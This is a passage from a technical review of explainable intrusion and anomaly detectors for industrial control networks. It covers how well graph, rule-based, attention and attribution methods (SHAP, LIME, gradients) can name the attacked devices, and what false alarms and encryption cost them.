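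Marino and colleagues tested localisation by running autoencoders on the device and connection sums and charting how many anomalies each device and connection had in each scenario. PC1 had many anomalies in the flood and scan scenarios, where PC2 had none. In the failed-login and changed-settings scenarios, PC2 had many and PC1 had none. Both relays, which were the targets of all four attacks, also had many. The anomalous connections were those between the relays and the attacking computer.

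The automation controller also had many anomalies in the two login scenarios, although nobody had attacked it. When a login fails or someone changes a setting, the relays send an alarm to the controller over DNP3, and this unusual traffic raised the controller's score. Marino and colleagues present this as a strength, since the model also detects an attack's side effects. But an operator who reads the result as a list of compromised devices could disconnect the controller, which would leave the intruder connected to both relays.

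The charts support the claim that the model can name the right devices, but the researchers do not report the share of alerts in which it did, or how often it also named uninvolved devices. No operators used the output, so the claim of better interpretability rests on the researchers' own reading of the charts.

The scenarios were also rather easy to localise, because every attack came from one of two computers put on the network for that purpose. If those computers were otherwise silent, a plain list of permitted address pairs would have picked out the same connections without a neural network. Localising would have been harder if an intruder had taken over the operator's workstation and changed the relay settings from there, because the only sign might have been a slight change in traffic from a familiar address.

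### What a sum can hide

When the software adds many connections together, it can easily hide a small change in one of them. Suppose that each connection's value normally varies by about 1 from window to window (its standard deviation), independently of the others. A sum of *m* connections then varies by about √*m*. If an intruder raises one connection from 4 to 8, the change is four times that connection's normal variation and should stand out. The total of two connections varies by about 1.4, so the same change is still nearly three times the normal variation. The total of 100 connections varies by about 10, so the change is less than half the normal variation and doesn't stand out.

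The same happens to a device with many partners, such as a controller that polls dozens of relays. The testbed was too small for this to matter much, but a real substation may be large enough for it to matter. The problem is worse if software examines devices and connections only after the network-level detector has raised an alert, because a change that disappears in the total never triggers that examination.

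### False names from many checks

Checking every connection in every window would avoid that problem, but each check can go wrong. The 3.4% false positive rate applies to the network level, and Marino and colleagues give no rates for devices or connections. Suppose that each connection's detector also wrongly flags 3.4% of normal windows and that the errors are independent. With ten connections, the chance of at least one false flag in a normal window is

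1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ ≈ 0.29, or 29%.

That is about 840 windows a day with at least one false flag. The 500-kilovolt substation described earlier has 78 devices on its Ethernet network. If one of them polled all the others, it would have 77 connections, and the chance of at least one false flag in a window would rise to 93%.

Checking connections only after a network-level alert would reduce false alarms, but it would not make the list of named connections reliable. If one connection were attacked, there would still be a 29% chance of wrongly naming at least one of ten others that were not.

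Real errors are rarely independent. When an engineer changes how often a controller polls its relays, all of the controller's connections may change together. False flags would then fall in fewer windows, with several in each. An operator might mistake such a group of flags for an attack on the whole substation.

A stricter threshold for each connection would reduce false flags, but setting one reliably takes a lot of normal traffic. To limit ten connections to one false flag a day in total, each check could be wrong only once in 28,800 windows. One connection takes ten days to produce that many windows, so a designer would need ten days of normal traffic to expect even one false flag, and far more to set the threshold with any confidence. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, had this problem with a single network-wide score. They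 had about a week of normal data and could not reliably set a false positive rate below 0.1%. With their ten-second windows, that rate allows a false alarm roughly every three hours. They cite a view that even one every six months can be too many for a plant.

### Forged and unknown addresses

A graph built from IP addresses identifies senders by the source addresses in their packets, which can be forged. The flood in the testbed used random source addresses, and each new address would add a device to the graph. A flood from 10,000 forged addresses could therefore leave the operator with 10,000 nonexistent suspects. The target is easier to find because all of those connections end at the same relay and add to its sum. The charts nevertheless show PC1 as the source of the flood, and Marino and colleagues do not explain how packets with forged addresses were counted as that computer's traffic.

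Koistinen and colleagues choose the graph's nodes in advance, so forged addresses cannot add many new suspects. Their graph of the SWaT water plant's network has nine nodes, for the controllers, workstations and other known machines, and any remaining address goes into a node called "Other IP". But a contractor's laptop and an intruder's computer would both go into that node, and someone would have to go back to the packets to tell them apart.

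Addresses can also make a detector look better than it is. If every attack in a dataset comes from the same few addresses, a model can learn to recognise the addresses instead of the attacks. *Enhanced Feature Extraction for IoT Network Intrusion Detection Using GNNs and KAN* (2026), which deals with internet-connected devices, therefore replaces the source addresses with others from a fixed range before training. This is sensible for a benchmark, but in a plant the software would have to keep a record of the original addresses so that the operator could find the device.

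### Graph-based detectors from 2025 and 2026

Most later designs use graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly updates its own numbers with those of its neighbours. After one round, a relay's numbers contain information about the controller it talks to, and after two, they also contain information about everything else that talks to that controller. This helps a model recognise patterns that involve several devices, but it can make the source of an anomaly harder to locate. In a network where one controller talks to every device, two rounds are enough for an anomaly at one relay to affect the numbers of all the others. The plain sums of the Network Transformer avoid this problem at the connection level.

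Some of these detectors do not name a device. *Towards Graph-based Self-learning of Industrial Process Behaviour for Anomaly Detection* (Meshram, Karch and colleagues, 2025) uses traffic from a miniature production plant that runs PROFINET, a protocol for fast exchanges between controllers and field devices. Each connection in the graph carries the previous and current message contents, the time between them and the difference in a message counter. Three models that could weight connections differently separated normal from abnormal operation perfectly, while a model that treated all connections alike failed. The models combined the numbers of all nodes into one summary to classify the whole graph, so the result applies only to the plant as a whole.

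Other designs score something smaller than the whole network. *Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Representations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) computes reconstruction errors from representations of individual flows (summaries of the packets in one exchange between two machines). A high error could lead an analyst to a particular exchange, but the detector is for general computer networks. *Hierarchical GNN Message Passing for Node-Level Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) is closer to what an operator needs because it evaluates detection device by device on several datasets and reports better results than competing methods.

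#### Fifteen right names out of 22

Koistinen and colleagues provide the most detailed test of naming devices from industrial traffic. Their model reconstructs the traffic features of each node every ten seconds and raises an alarm based on the average error over all nodes. Averaging has the same weakness as adding, because one controller's error counts for only a ninth of the score. The nodes with the largest errors become the suspects. The team ran the model on recordings of the 41 attacks on SWaT and checked the suspects against the documented targets.

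The model failed when it had only flow data, such as the number of bytes and the variety of ports. At one threshold, it detected 36 attacks but also flagged 88% of normal windows. A stricter threshold cut false positives to 0.1% but reduced the number of detected attacks to nine. The alarms consistently pointed to the wrong controllers, and Koistinen and colleagues concluded that the model had caught the attacks by chance. It probably failed because the SWaT attacks mostly falsify sensor values or switch pumps and valves, which barely affects how many packets the devices exchange. Marino and colleagues had tested floods, scans and logins, which do affect the number of packets.

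The results improved when Koistinen and colleagues added three features from the message contents, including the average of the numerical values in the messages. The model then raised alarms for 22 attacks and named a correct controller in 15 of them (68%). Those 15 attacks are 42% of the 36 that had a physical effect.

Their scoring was generous. An alarm counted as correct if at least one of the controllers it named was the source of the trouble or directly affected by it, however many others it listed. The alarm for one attack on a pump named every controller in the plant and still counted. Another alarm counted even though the attackers had manipulated a pump, a valve and a level sensor in the first stage of the plant and it named only the controller of the sixth. Without these two, the result is 13 out of 22. Chance also plays a part, since a random list of three of the plant's six controllers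 would include a given target half the time.

The controller of the sixth stage appeared in at least 12 of the 22 alarms, although only one of those attacks directly involved that stage's equipment. Koistinen and colleagues explain that the plant is a closed loop, so disturbances in the first stage often show up in the sixth. The sixth stage also takes part when the plant flushes its filters, a process that several attacks disrupted. These are side effects, like the relays' alarms in the substation. An operator who saw the same controller named for a dozen different problems would probably start ignoring it.

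Koistinen and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic model can trace an attack only as far as the controller. SWaT's six controllers each handle eight or nine sensors and actuators on average, so even when the model names the right controller, staff must still search among its devices. The researchers expect the model to be more useful in plants with hundreds of controllers, but they have not yet tested it there. Encryption could also be an obstacle, because the model needs to read message contents.

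#### A 96% score that means little

Razani and Alirezapouri (2026), in *PTMTD*, report a much higher figure, an average accuracy of 95.93%, for identifying which of four relays in a power-grid testbed an event affects. Their model's inputs are mostly electrical measurements such as voltages and currents, not packets. They contrast it with GraphKAN, a detector that builds its graph from network information such as addresses and ports. GraphKAN classifies events but does not name a relay.

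The dataset does not record which relay each event affected, so Razani and Alirezapouri created these labels themselves. They labelled a relay as affected during an attack if the average of its measurements was more than three standard deviations from normal. The model receives the same measurements as input, so its accuracy shows how well it reproduces this rule, which may not identify the relay that was attacked.

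By this rule, each relay is affected in only 4.4% to 5.1% of attack samples. Razani and Alirezapouri point out that a program that always output "not affected" would be right about 95% of the time. They recommend that future work report precision (the share of named relays that were affected) and recall (the share of affected relays that the model named), but they give neither for their own model.

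The graph probably doesn't help to tell the relays apart either. According to the paper's description, all four nodes start with the same summary of the measurements. Updating identical nodes with each other's numbers leaves them identical, so any difference between the relays must come from the output layers that follow.

#### Explaining a graph detector afterwards

Software can also search for the important edges after a graph detector has raised an alert. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) does this for a detector that works on a computer's audit logs. In the detector's graph, the nodes are programs, files and network connections, and the edges are events, such as a web server starting a command shell. One of the paper's methods looks for a small set of edges that is enough to reproduce the high anomaly score. Explaining an event takes three to five seconds on average.

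They found that standard methods could select different edges after a slight change in the starting conditions, because logs often contain several plausible explanations for the same anomaly. Their own method averages over many possible explanations for a steadier result. The dashboard that would show analysts the explanations has not been built yet, and the method would need to be tested on industrial traffic. Control networks are repetitive, so they might well also produce several plausible explanations for the same anomaly.

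#### Finding the compromised device from timing

An intruder who controls a device that forwards other devices' messages can defeat any method that relies on addresses. *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (Cibin, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack on Sampled Values, a protocol that carries current and voltage measurements to protection relays. The intruder blocks the real messages and sends false ones with the same sender identifier, at the same rate and with the correct counter values. The connection would look almost unchanged in a graph. If a detector flagged the false measurements, it would wrongly identify the usual sender as their source.

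Cibin and colleagues use timing instead of a graph. In a 50-hertz grid, the sender typically publishes 4,000 messages a second, so each one has a predictable arrival time. Their software estimates the distribution of delays at several devices in a ring, where each device passes messages on to the next. If a device interferes with messages it forwards, it disturbs this timing, and a neural network compares the disturbances around the ring to locate the intruder. They report that the method located intruders accurately in tests that included industrial equipment at Elia, the Belgian grid operator.

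They describe finding the source of an attack in digital substations as "largely unexplored" and know of only three earlier works on it, all of which depend on centrally programmable network switches that most substations do not have. The timing method works on ordinary networks, but it needs messages that arrive thousands of times a second on a fixed schedule. A controller that polls a relay every few seconds provides far fewer arrival times to compare.

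## Detectors built from rules, protocol fields and attention weights

The Network Transformer can narrow an alert to one connection, but its sums do not show what was sent over it. Detectors that model each protocol field separately can include that information in the alert.

### One field at a time

In *Reading between the fields*, Yüksel, den Hartog and Etalle (2016) made an early case for this approach. They wrote that few organisations used anomaly detectors because they raised many false alarms and their alerts gave security officers little to act on. Their framework learns a human-readable model of the network's communication and describes alerts in the same terms. They compared it on several ICS datasets with two other detectors that analyse message contents, and reported an excellent balance between detection and false alarms.

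*From System Specification to Anomaly Detection (and back)* (Fauri, dos Santos, den Hartog, Etalle and colleagues, 2017) describes a related method using a remote plant that fills medicine bottles. Two stations each add one ingredient. To set the amounts, a remote terminal unit sends the PLC a Modbus message with function code 16 ("write to several registers"), a register address and the new value. The detector identifies each variable by the device's IP address and the variable's type and memory address. It learns ranges of values and alert thresholds from normal traffic.

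Suppose that the plant normally uses 40 ml of the first ingredient and 50 ml of the second, and an intruder changes the first amount to 65. With invented addresses and training data, a simple field-by-field check would look like this:

| Field | Seen | Expected from training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Terminal unit | Terminal unit | Normal |
| Function code | 16 (write) | 4 (read) or 16 (write) | Normal |
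| Register | 12 | 12 or 13 | Normal |
| Value for register 12 | 65 | 38 to 42 | Abnormal |

The alert can show that somebody wrote 65 to register 12 of this PLC, where the detector expected 38 to 42. This explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relied on, because the broken limit is what raised the alert. It may still not be useful, because the operator may not know what register 12 does and Modbus does not provide that information. Fauri and colleagues therefore use software to sort the variables into sensors, counters, constants and others, and to plot their values over time so that an expert can name them. The alert could then read "first ingredient: 65 ml", which a plant engineer can judge at once.

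A model of single fields misses attacks in which every value is normal. An intruder could swap the two amounts, so that each bottle gets 50 ml of the first ingredient and 40 ml of the second. The total is still 90 ml, so the sensor that checks the volume would pass a possibly poisonous mixture. If the plant also makes products with 50 and 60 ml, and with 30 and 40 ml, the model would miss the swap too, because both values occurred in training. Fauri and colleagues can catch it by treating the two amounts as one compound variable, since the pair (50, 40) never occurred in training. But an expert has to know which variables belong together. A plant with 1,000 variables has 499,500 possible pairs, and checking all of them would bring back the false alarms that come from many checks.

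Attacks that depend on the timing of legitimate commands are even harder to detect. Fauri and colleagues give the example of rapidly opening and closing a water valve to burst a pipe, and accept that anomaly detection catches only the simpler attacks on a process. Other researchers model the order of Modbus messages. In *Modeling Modbus TCP for Intrusion Detection*, Faisal, Cardenas and Wool point out that the designer of such a model must decide how much training data is enough, retrain the model after configuration changes and produce alert messages that people understand. They propose adding specifications of the protocol and the plant's configuration.

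### A decision tree beside a neural network

A neuro-symbolic detector combines a neural network with readable rules. The detector that Alemayehu and colleagues presented in August 2026 is a loose combination of this kind, built to recognise floods of traffic that overwhelm a network. It learns from labelled attacks as well as normal traffic. A small neural network scores the latest 16 flow records together, and a decision tree scores only the newest one. The final score is a weighted average:

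score = *a* × (network's score) + (1 − *a*) × (tree's score)

The designers use separate validation data to choose the weight *a* and the alert threshold that catch the most attacks without exceeding a set false positive rate.

In one of their examples, the network gave an attack a score of only 0.006 and would have missed it. The tree applied four tests:

1. The smallest packet sent was no larger than 79 bytes.
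2. The average gap between packets was no longer than 2.45 seconds (it was 20 millionths of a second).
3. The packets carried an acknowledgement flag.
4. The sender's initial window, a limit on how much data it will accept at once, was no larger than 7,016 bytes (it was 5,840).

All training records that passed these tests were attacks, so the tree's score was 1. With *a* at 0.975, the final score was 0.975 × 0.006 + 0.025 × 1 ≈ 0.031, above the threshold of 0.019. The alert includes the four tests as its explanation.

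That explanation is faithful because the tree supplied most of the score. But the detector attaches the tree's path to every alert, including those that the network causes. If the network had given 0.5 and the tree 0, the score would have been about 0.49 and the path would have described normal traffic. On Edge-IIoTset, one of the three public benchmarks, the tree alone missed 14,932 of 50,571 attack windows in one run, while the hybrid caught them all. About 30% of the hybrid's correct alerts therefore came with a tree path that would not have raised an alert on its own. On CIC-DDoS2019, there could be as few as 18 such alerts among more than 21,000.

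#### Accuracy and what the rules revealed

The hybrid missed 0.08% of attack windows on CIC-DDoS2019, averaged over ten training runs with a false positive limit of 1%. The network alone missed 0.26% and the tree alone 0.17%. The hybrid also raised more false alarms than the network, which offsets part of its advantage. A tree with only two tests per decision did as well as the hybrid on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall (99.37% against 99.36%), so a much shorter explanation would not have lowered F1 on this dataset.

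Alemayehu and colleagues trained on one day's recordings and tested on another day's, which contained mostly new kinds of flood attack. The tree missed 3.13% of attack windows and flagged 0.40% of normal ones, while the network flagged 45% of normal windows. They attribute the network's false alarms mainly to a shuffled file in which windows labelled normal were full of attack records, rather than to a real change in traffic. Their selection procedure had already set the network's weight to zero, so the hybrid behaved exactly like the tree.

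The benchmarks are weak evidence. In Edge-IIoTset, 99.8% of test records also appear in the training data. In a third benchmark, CICIoT23, the tree relied on gaps between packets that were far too long for a flood attack, and the team concluded that this feature probably reflected when the data had been recorded. A black box could have used the same shortcut without anyone noticing, which is a good argument for readable rules even if no operator looks at them. The rules were also less stable on some benchmarks than on others. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the five most important features overlapped between training runs by an average of 0.72 on CIC-DDoS2019 but only 0.46 on CICIoT23.

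#### Cost on a plant gateway

On a Siemens industrial gateway, the detector took 2.9 milliseconds per window and used 31 megabytes of memory. The neural network accounts for nearly all of the computation. The team measured this on an earlier version trained with a less strict split of the data, but speed and memory depend on the design rather than the training. That version also recognised floods of Modbus messages and MQTT (a messaging protocol for connected devices), although the devices under attack were software imitations. It missed 5.6% of a slow attack that holds connections open like a legitimate client.

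The number of false alerts is a bigger obstacle than the computation required. At 340 decisions a second, a limit of 1% would produce about 7,400 false alerts an hour on CIC-DDoS2019. A limit of 0.1% reduces this to 313 an hour and raises the share of missed attacks only to 0.11%. Merging alerts from the same sender would reduce the number further.

### Attention as a map of the plant

Rules work best when a detector can decide from a few measurements. Attention can weigh many inputs at once, and researchers have used its weights as an explanation. The Network Transformer uses attention to combine packets. The graph model of Koistinen and colleagues, which identified a correct controller in 15 of 22 alarms from SWaT's network traffic, uses it twice, first to combine each node's recent readings and then to combine information from different nodes. The team also ran the model on process data,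 with one node for each of SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators.

For each node *i*, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*ᵢ, and for each node *j* a list called a key, *k*ⱼ. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives a measure of how relevant *j* is to *i*. The model then converts these measures into weights:

relevance(*i*, *j*) = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / (√*d* × *T*) + *S*(*i*, *j*)

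weight(*i*, *j*) = e^relevance(*i*, *j*) / (sum of e^relevance(*i*, *m*) over all nodes *m*)

*d* is the length of the lists, and *T* is a learned number that controls how evenly the weights are spread. *S* is larger for nodes that have behaved similarly, and it can include a map of which components are connected. If a tank's level sensor had relevance values of 2 for the inlet valve, 1 for a pump and 0 for a distant valve, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

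The model keeps only the six largest weights for each node, uses them to weight and sum the information from those neighbours, and adds some of the node's own information. A final network reconstructs the readings. When an alarm goes off, arrows show the strongest attention weights to and from the nodes with the largest errors. In an attack on a pressure sensor in the third stage of the plant, the arrows connected the sensor to a flow meter in the sixth. This dependency is real because both take part in flushing the filters.

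#### False alarms and changing conditions

Koistinen and colleagues first set the threshold on the anomaly score to maximise F1. With process data, the model then detected 15 attacks and flagged 0.4% of normal windows. When they instead raised an alarm only if the score jumped from one window to the next, the model detected 20 attacks and flagged 0.1% of normal windows. Under this rule, a long attack tends to cause an alarm when it starts and again when it spreads, instead of one in every window. F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.03 because it counts every attack window without an alarm as an error, even if the operator already knows about the attack. An attacker who changes the readings slowly enough might never cause a jump large enough to raise an alarm.

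The low false positive rate rose to about 1%, or three to four alarms an hour, when the team applied the model trained on 2015 data to normal data from 2017. The same few sensors kept causing the alarms, which suggested that their readings had drifted. Naming the sensors was useful here because an engineer could go and check them. Setting a new threshold with 2017 data brought false alarms back under control on recordings from 2019, but the model no longer detected attacks effectively. Retraining it on the 2017 data did not solve this. The researchers suspect that somebody had changed the plant's configuration.

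#### What the weights may fail to show

A large attention weight does not necessarily mean that a node influenced the output. If two pumps both pass the value 2 to a level sensor's node, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A diagram of the weights would show a thick arrow from one pump in the first case and from the other pump in the second. Each node also keeps some of its own information, which bypasses the weights between nodes.

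In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied models that classify text and found that they could often change the attention weights greatly with almost no effect on the prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that this did not make the original weights meaningless. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, they argued, so a fair alternative has to come from a whole trained model, not from weights swapped in afterwards. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

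The reply is persuasive, but it means that faithfulness has to be tested for each model. Anomaly detectors raise a further difficulty because attention helps produce the reconstructed reading, while the alarm comes from the difference between that reading and the real one. An arrow from a valve to a level sensor may show that the model used the valve to estimate the level, but that doesn't mean the valve caused the level to deviate. A direct test would be to remove the arrow's weight and see whether the anomaly score changes.

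Koistinen and colleagues instead compared the arrows with the plant's documented layout and with published cause-and-effect maps. They judged the arrows right or partly right for 12 of 20 alarms from process data and 14 of 22 from network traffic. This comparison tests whether the arrows are physically plausible, and the standard was lenient. In an attack on one pump, for example, none of the three suspects was the pump, but the researchers still counted the arrows as correct because one of several arrows from a flow meter pointed to the pump. The researchers, who describe themselves as non-experts on the plant, did the judging themselves.

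They also acknowledge that attention picks up correlations that aren't causal. Arrows often connected pumps and valves that behaved alike, even when they were far apart. Adding a map of the plant to *S* removed the meaningless arrows in their example. Giving a model this knowledge makes sense, but it weakens the arrows as evidence. In the earlier example, adding 2 to the distant valve's relevance would raise its weight from 0.09 to 0.42, equal to the inlet valve's. The arrows would look more like the plant diagram partly because the designers had put the diagram in. A strong map can also hide real connections between distant stages.

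### Do readable detectors miss more attacks?

*Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?* (Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues, 2022) reviews 70 anomaly detectors for industrial process data, 63% of which used neural networks. It then introduces four checks that apply to one sensor or actuator at a time. The checks raise an alert if a value is too high or low, changes too fast, stays the same for too long or too short a time, or occurs unusually often or rarely. Each check learns a normal range and doubles its width to allow for noise, so a range of 38 to 42 becomes 36 to 44.

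Used together, the checks detected 27 of 36 attacks on SWaT. Twelve published detectors with more complex methods averaged 25, though the two best found 32. The team also ran three complex detectors on other datasets:

| Attacks detected | Four simple checks | Neural network (Seq2SeqNN) | State model (TABOR) | Pattern analysis (PASAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, water treatment | 75% | 72% | 67% | 44% |
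| WADI, water distribution | 64% | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| WDT, water distribution | 22% | 4% | 18% | 12% |
| HAI, power generation and storage | 86% | 4% | 70% | 4% |

The simple checks also identify a component directly. The check for fast changes identified the attacked component in 21 of the 25 SWaT attacks it detected, and the check for high and low values did so in 18 of 23. Together, the four checks raised 23 separate false alarms on SWaT's four days of attack data, about six a day.

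The comparison probably makes the simple checks look somewhat better than they are. The team left out seven of SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators because their later behaviour did not match the training data. Other researchers also leave out sensors, but a plant could not know in advance which ones to exclude, so it would see more false alarms than the results suggest. Adapting the complex detectors to new datasets took a lot of manual work, and their very low scores on HAI may partly reflect poor settings. Many of the attacks were also crude, though Wolsing and colleagues point out that real ones can be too, and cite an intruder in Florida who raised a chemical in the water supply to about 100 times its usual concentration.

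More complex models sometimes detect more attacks. With thresholds set to maximise F1, the graph model of Koistinen and colleagues detected 15 SWaT attacks from process data, while an ordinary autoencoder detected five. Their F1 scores were close, at 0.77 and 0.72, because one long attack made up a large share of the attack data. Reporting only F1 can therefore obscure the difference in the number of attacks detected, which matters most to an operator. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wagner and colleagues (2022) question whether the 99% detection rates reported for machine-learning detectors hold for unknown attacks.

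#### A readable equation for each sensor

Checks on single sensors cannot detect a reading that is normal by itself but inconsistent with the others. A 2025 detector called GeCo addresses this with equations. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, had software try many simple formulas for each sensor and keep the one that best fitted past data. For a water tank in SWaT, it found:

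next level = 1.0 × current level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

With a level of 500, an inflow of 2.5 and an outflow of 2.0, the predicted next level is 500.095. Suppose an attacker makes the sensor report 501 instead, and keeps adding 1 at each step. Each reading is only about 0.9 above the prediction, which might pass as noise, but GeCo accumulates the errors and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. An engineer can see that the level is rising faster than the inflow allows, but cannot tell from the equation whether the level sensor or one of the flow meters is wrong. A leak would also make the prediction wrong.

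GeCo did better than five other detectors on most measures and about as well as rules written by experts. Writing such rules by hand is hard. The paper mentions that a group from Singapore's public water agency failed to produce a model of SWaT after months of work.

On current evidence, a plant can use a readable detector for its process data without losing much detection performance, at least against attacks like those in the benchmarks. The evidence for network traffic is thinner and comes mostly from the detectors' own designers.

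### What encryption hides

Models of protocol fields need to read the messages, but OPC UA, the protocol that carries named data items, has a mode that signs and encrypts its messages. *Residual Observability and Attack Detectability in Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (Ha, Beuster and colleagues, 2026) examines what a detector can still use. Packet sizes, directions and timing remain visible, and so do the outer message types. These types show when a client opens or closes a secure channel, but they are the same for all ordinary requests.

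The team recorded about 42 hours of encrypted traffic on an industrial testbed with a private 5G network. The attacker controlled a client that the server already trusted. Four classifiers trained on labelled attacks classified five-second windows of traffic. The table gives the median share of attack windows they detected.

| Attack | What the client does | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Publish flood | Sends batches of requests without waiting for replies | 92% |
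| Browsing | Explores the server's data items | 86% |
| Path translation | Asks the server to look up many paths to data items | 83% |
| Channel exhaustion | Opens secure channels and keeps them open | 69% |

These figures cover four levels of activity, and quieter attacks were harder to detect. Detection of browsing fell from 100% at the busiest level to 62% at the quietest. Channel exhaustion had the lowest detection rate overall, but the classifiers detected nearly all windows in which the attacker was opening channels, and an operator might need only one of those detections. Most of the missed windows fell in the pauses between, which the researchers also labelled as attack. The false positive rate was about 5%, which would mean some 860 false alerts a day with five-second windows.

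Even when detection works, the explanation could show that clients opened unusually many channels or that packets arrived unusually fast, but not which data items a client read or what it wrote. Ha and colleagues also combined all connections in each window, so their features would not identify the client. A designer could keep the connections separate, because the addresses remain visible.

The remaining features can also carry overlapping information. For channel exhaustion, timing features alone detected 68% of attack windows, channel features alone 65%, and all features together 69%, and removing either group made almost no difference. An explanation could therefore reasonably credit either timing or the channels, and an operator who saw only one of these explanations might misunderstand the attack.

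All four attacks show up in size and timing because they create extra activity. The intruder in the bottling plant only changes one number in a message that the PLC already expects. If that message were encrypted, it would probably have the same size and arrive at the same time as a legitimate one. The traffic model of Koistinen and colleagues similarly failed to detect attacks reliably on SWaT until the team added message contents.

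A plant can avoid some of this loss by using the OPC UA mode that signs messages without encrypting them, which prevents tampering in transit but lets anyone on the network read the process values. It can also take the readings from the SCADA server after decryption. A detector there could check the reported values but would not see commands that bypass the server, such as commands sent directly to a PLC from an intruder's laptop.

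## Scoring which inputs raised the alarm

A plant can keep a black-box detector and add post-hoc attribution, which scores each input after an alert. There are several scoring methods, and they can give different results for the same alert.

### Ranking inputs by their own error

The cheapest method reuses numbers that the detector has already computed. If input *j* had the value xⱼ and the detector rebuilt or predicted it as x̂ⱼ, the input's score is

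sⱼ = (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

and software lists the inputs from the highest score to the lowest. In the port scan example from the start, the number of ports would come first with 0.36. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, use this ranking as the yardstick for more elaborate methods. It requires the detector's output for each input, but not its weights.

The ranking shows where a prediction failed, which may not be where the trouble started. Suppose a detector predicts a tank's level from the flow into it, and an intruder makes the flow meter read too high. Once false readings fill the detector's window, it predicts that they will continue, so the flow meter's error is small. It also predicts that the level will rise, but the real level doesn't. The level sensor then has the largest error, although nobody has tampered with it.

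*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026), a paper on sound recordings, mentions two other weaknesses of autoencoders. They sometimes reconstruct an anomaly well, which leaves little error to rank, and they can react to irrelevant correlations.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) treats the inputs as players and the model's output as the proceeds.

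Take a window with two unusual inputs. Many packets alone raise the anomaly score by 2, a new port alone raises it by 1, and both together raise it by 5. The combination therefore accounts for 2 points that neither input produces alone. To divide the 5 points, SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Many packets add | New port adds |
|---|---|---|
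| Packets first | 2 | 3 |
| Port first | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

The shares are 3 and 2. For any number of inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where *n* is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when it knows only the inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The shares always add up to the total, and an input that never changes the output gets nothing. The baseline value, as *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) defines it, is the model's average output over a set of background data. The baseline and the shares together make up the model's output for the window.

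A detector can't run with inputs missing, so software fills the gaps with values from the background data. Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025), in *ShaTS*, combine the known inputs with each of *K* background windows in turn and average the results:

v(S) ≈ (1/K) × [f(x_S, b₁) + f(x_S, b₂) + … + f(x_S, b_K)]

Here *f* is the detector, x_S holds the observed values of the inputs in *S*, and each *b* supplies values for the other inputs. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, requires only permission to run the detector on new data. Faster versions such as TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP use the internal structure of decision trees and neural networks, respectively.

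### Local linear fits

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the window, runs the detector on each and fits a linear formula to the results:

score ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Its coefficients *w* are the attribution. LIME also only needs to run the detector.

LIME's scores can differ from SHAP's because LIME estimates how a small change in each input would affect the score now, while SHAP divides the whole rise from normal among the inputs. In the example above, the rise in the score could follow the formula 2p + q + 2pq, where *p* is the packet count and *q* the new port's traffic, both on a scale from 0 (normal) to 1 (as observed). At the observed values, the score rises by 4 per unit of *p* and by 3 per unit of *q*, so LIME would give about 4 and 3 instead of SHAP's 3 and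 2. Both rank the packets first here, but with more inputs the rankings can differ too.

LEMNA, designed for security applications, also fits a simple model to altered copies. The model combines several linear formulas, so it can follow a curve that a single line would miss. A penalty keeps the coefficients of neighbouring inputs similar, which suits consecutive readings from one sensor.

None of these methods shows that packets and port together added 2 points. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for each pair of inputs to the local fit to capture such combined effects. Ideally, this method would return 2 for the packets, 1 for the port and 2 for the pair. It describes each input by a short list of numbers and computes each pair's coefficient from the two inputs' lists, so the computation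 grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. However, it then adds the pair coefficients to the individual ones to produce a single ranking. The operator would need to see the separate terms to know that the combination mattered.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. A neural network can compute the gradients for all its inputs in one backward pass through its layers, without any altered copies. This requires access to the network's weights, which a vendor may not provide. Fung and colleagues compute a saliency map by multiplying each input by its gradient:

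saliencyⱼ = xⱼ × (∂E / ∂xⱼ)

where *E* is the detector's total error. If *E* follows the formula above, the packets get 1 × 4 = 4 and the port gets 1 × 3 = 3. These add up to 7, although the score rose by only 5. The multiplication can also hide an input. If the data represent a closed valve as 0, a valve that an intruder has forced shut gets a saliency of 0, however strongly the detector relies on it.

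Integrated gradients avoid both problems by averaging the gradient along a path from a normal window to the observed one, then multiplying by the difference between the two windows. In the example, this gives 3 and 2, the same as SHAP. The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | Access to the detector | Normal data for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Error ranking | Its prediction for each input | None |
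| SHAP (Kernel SHAP) | Permission to run it | A background sample |
| LIME, LEMNA | Permission to run it | None |
| Saliency map | Its weights | None |
| Integrated gradients | Its weights | One normal window |

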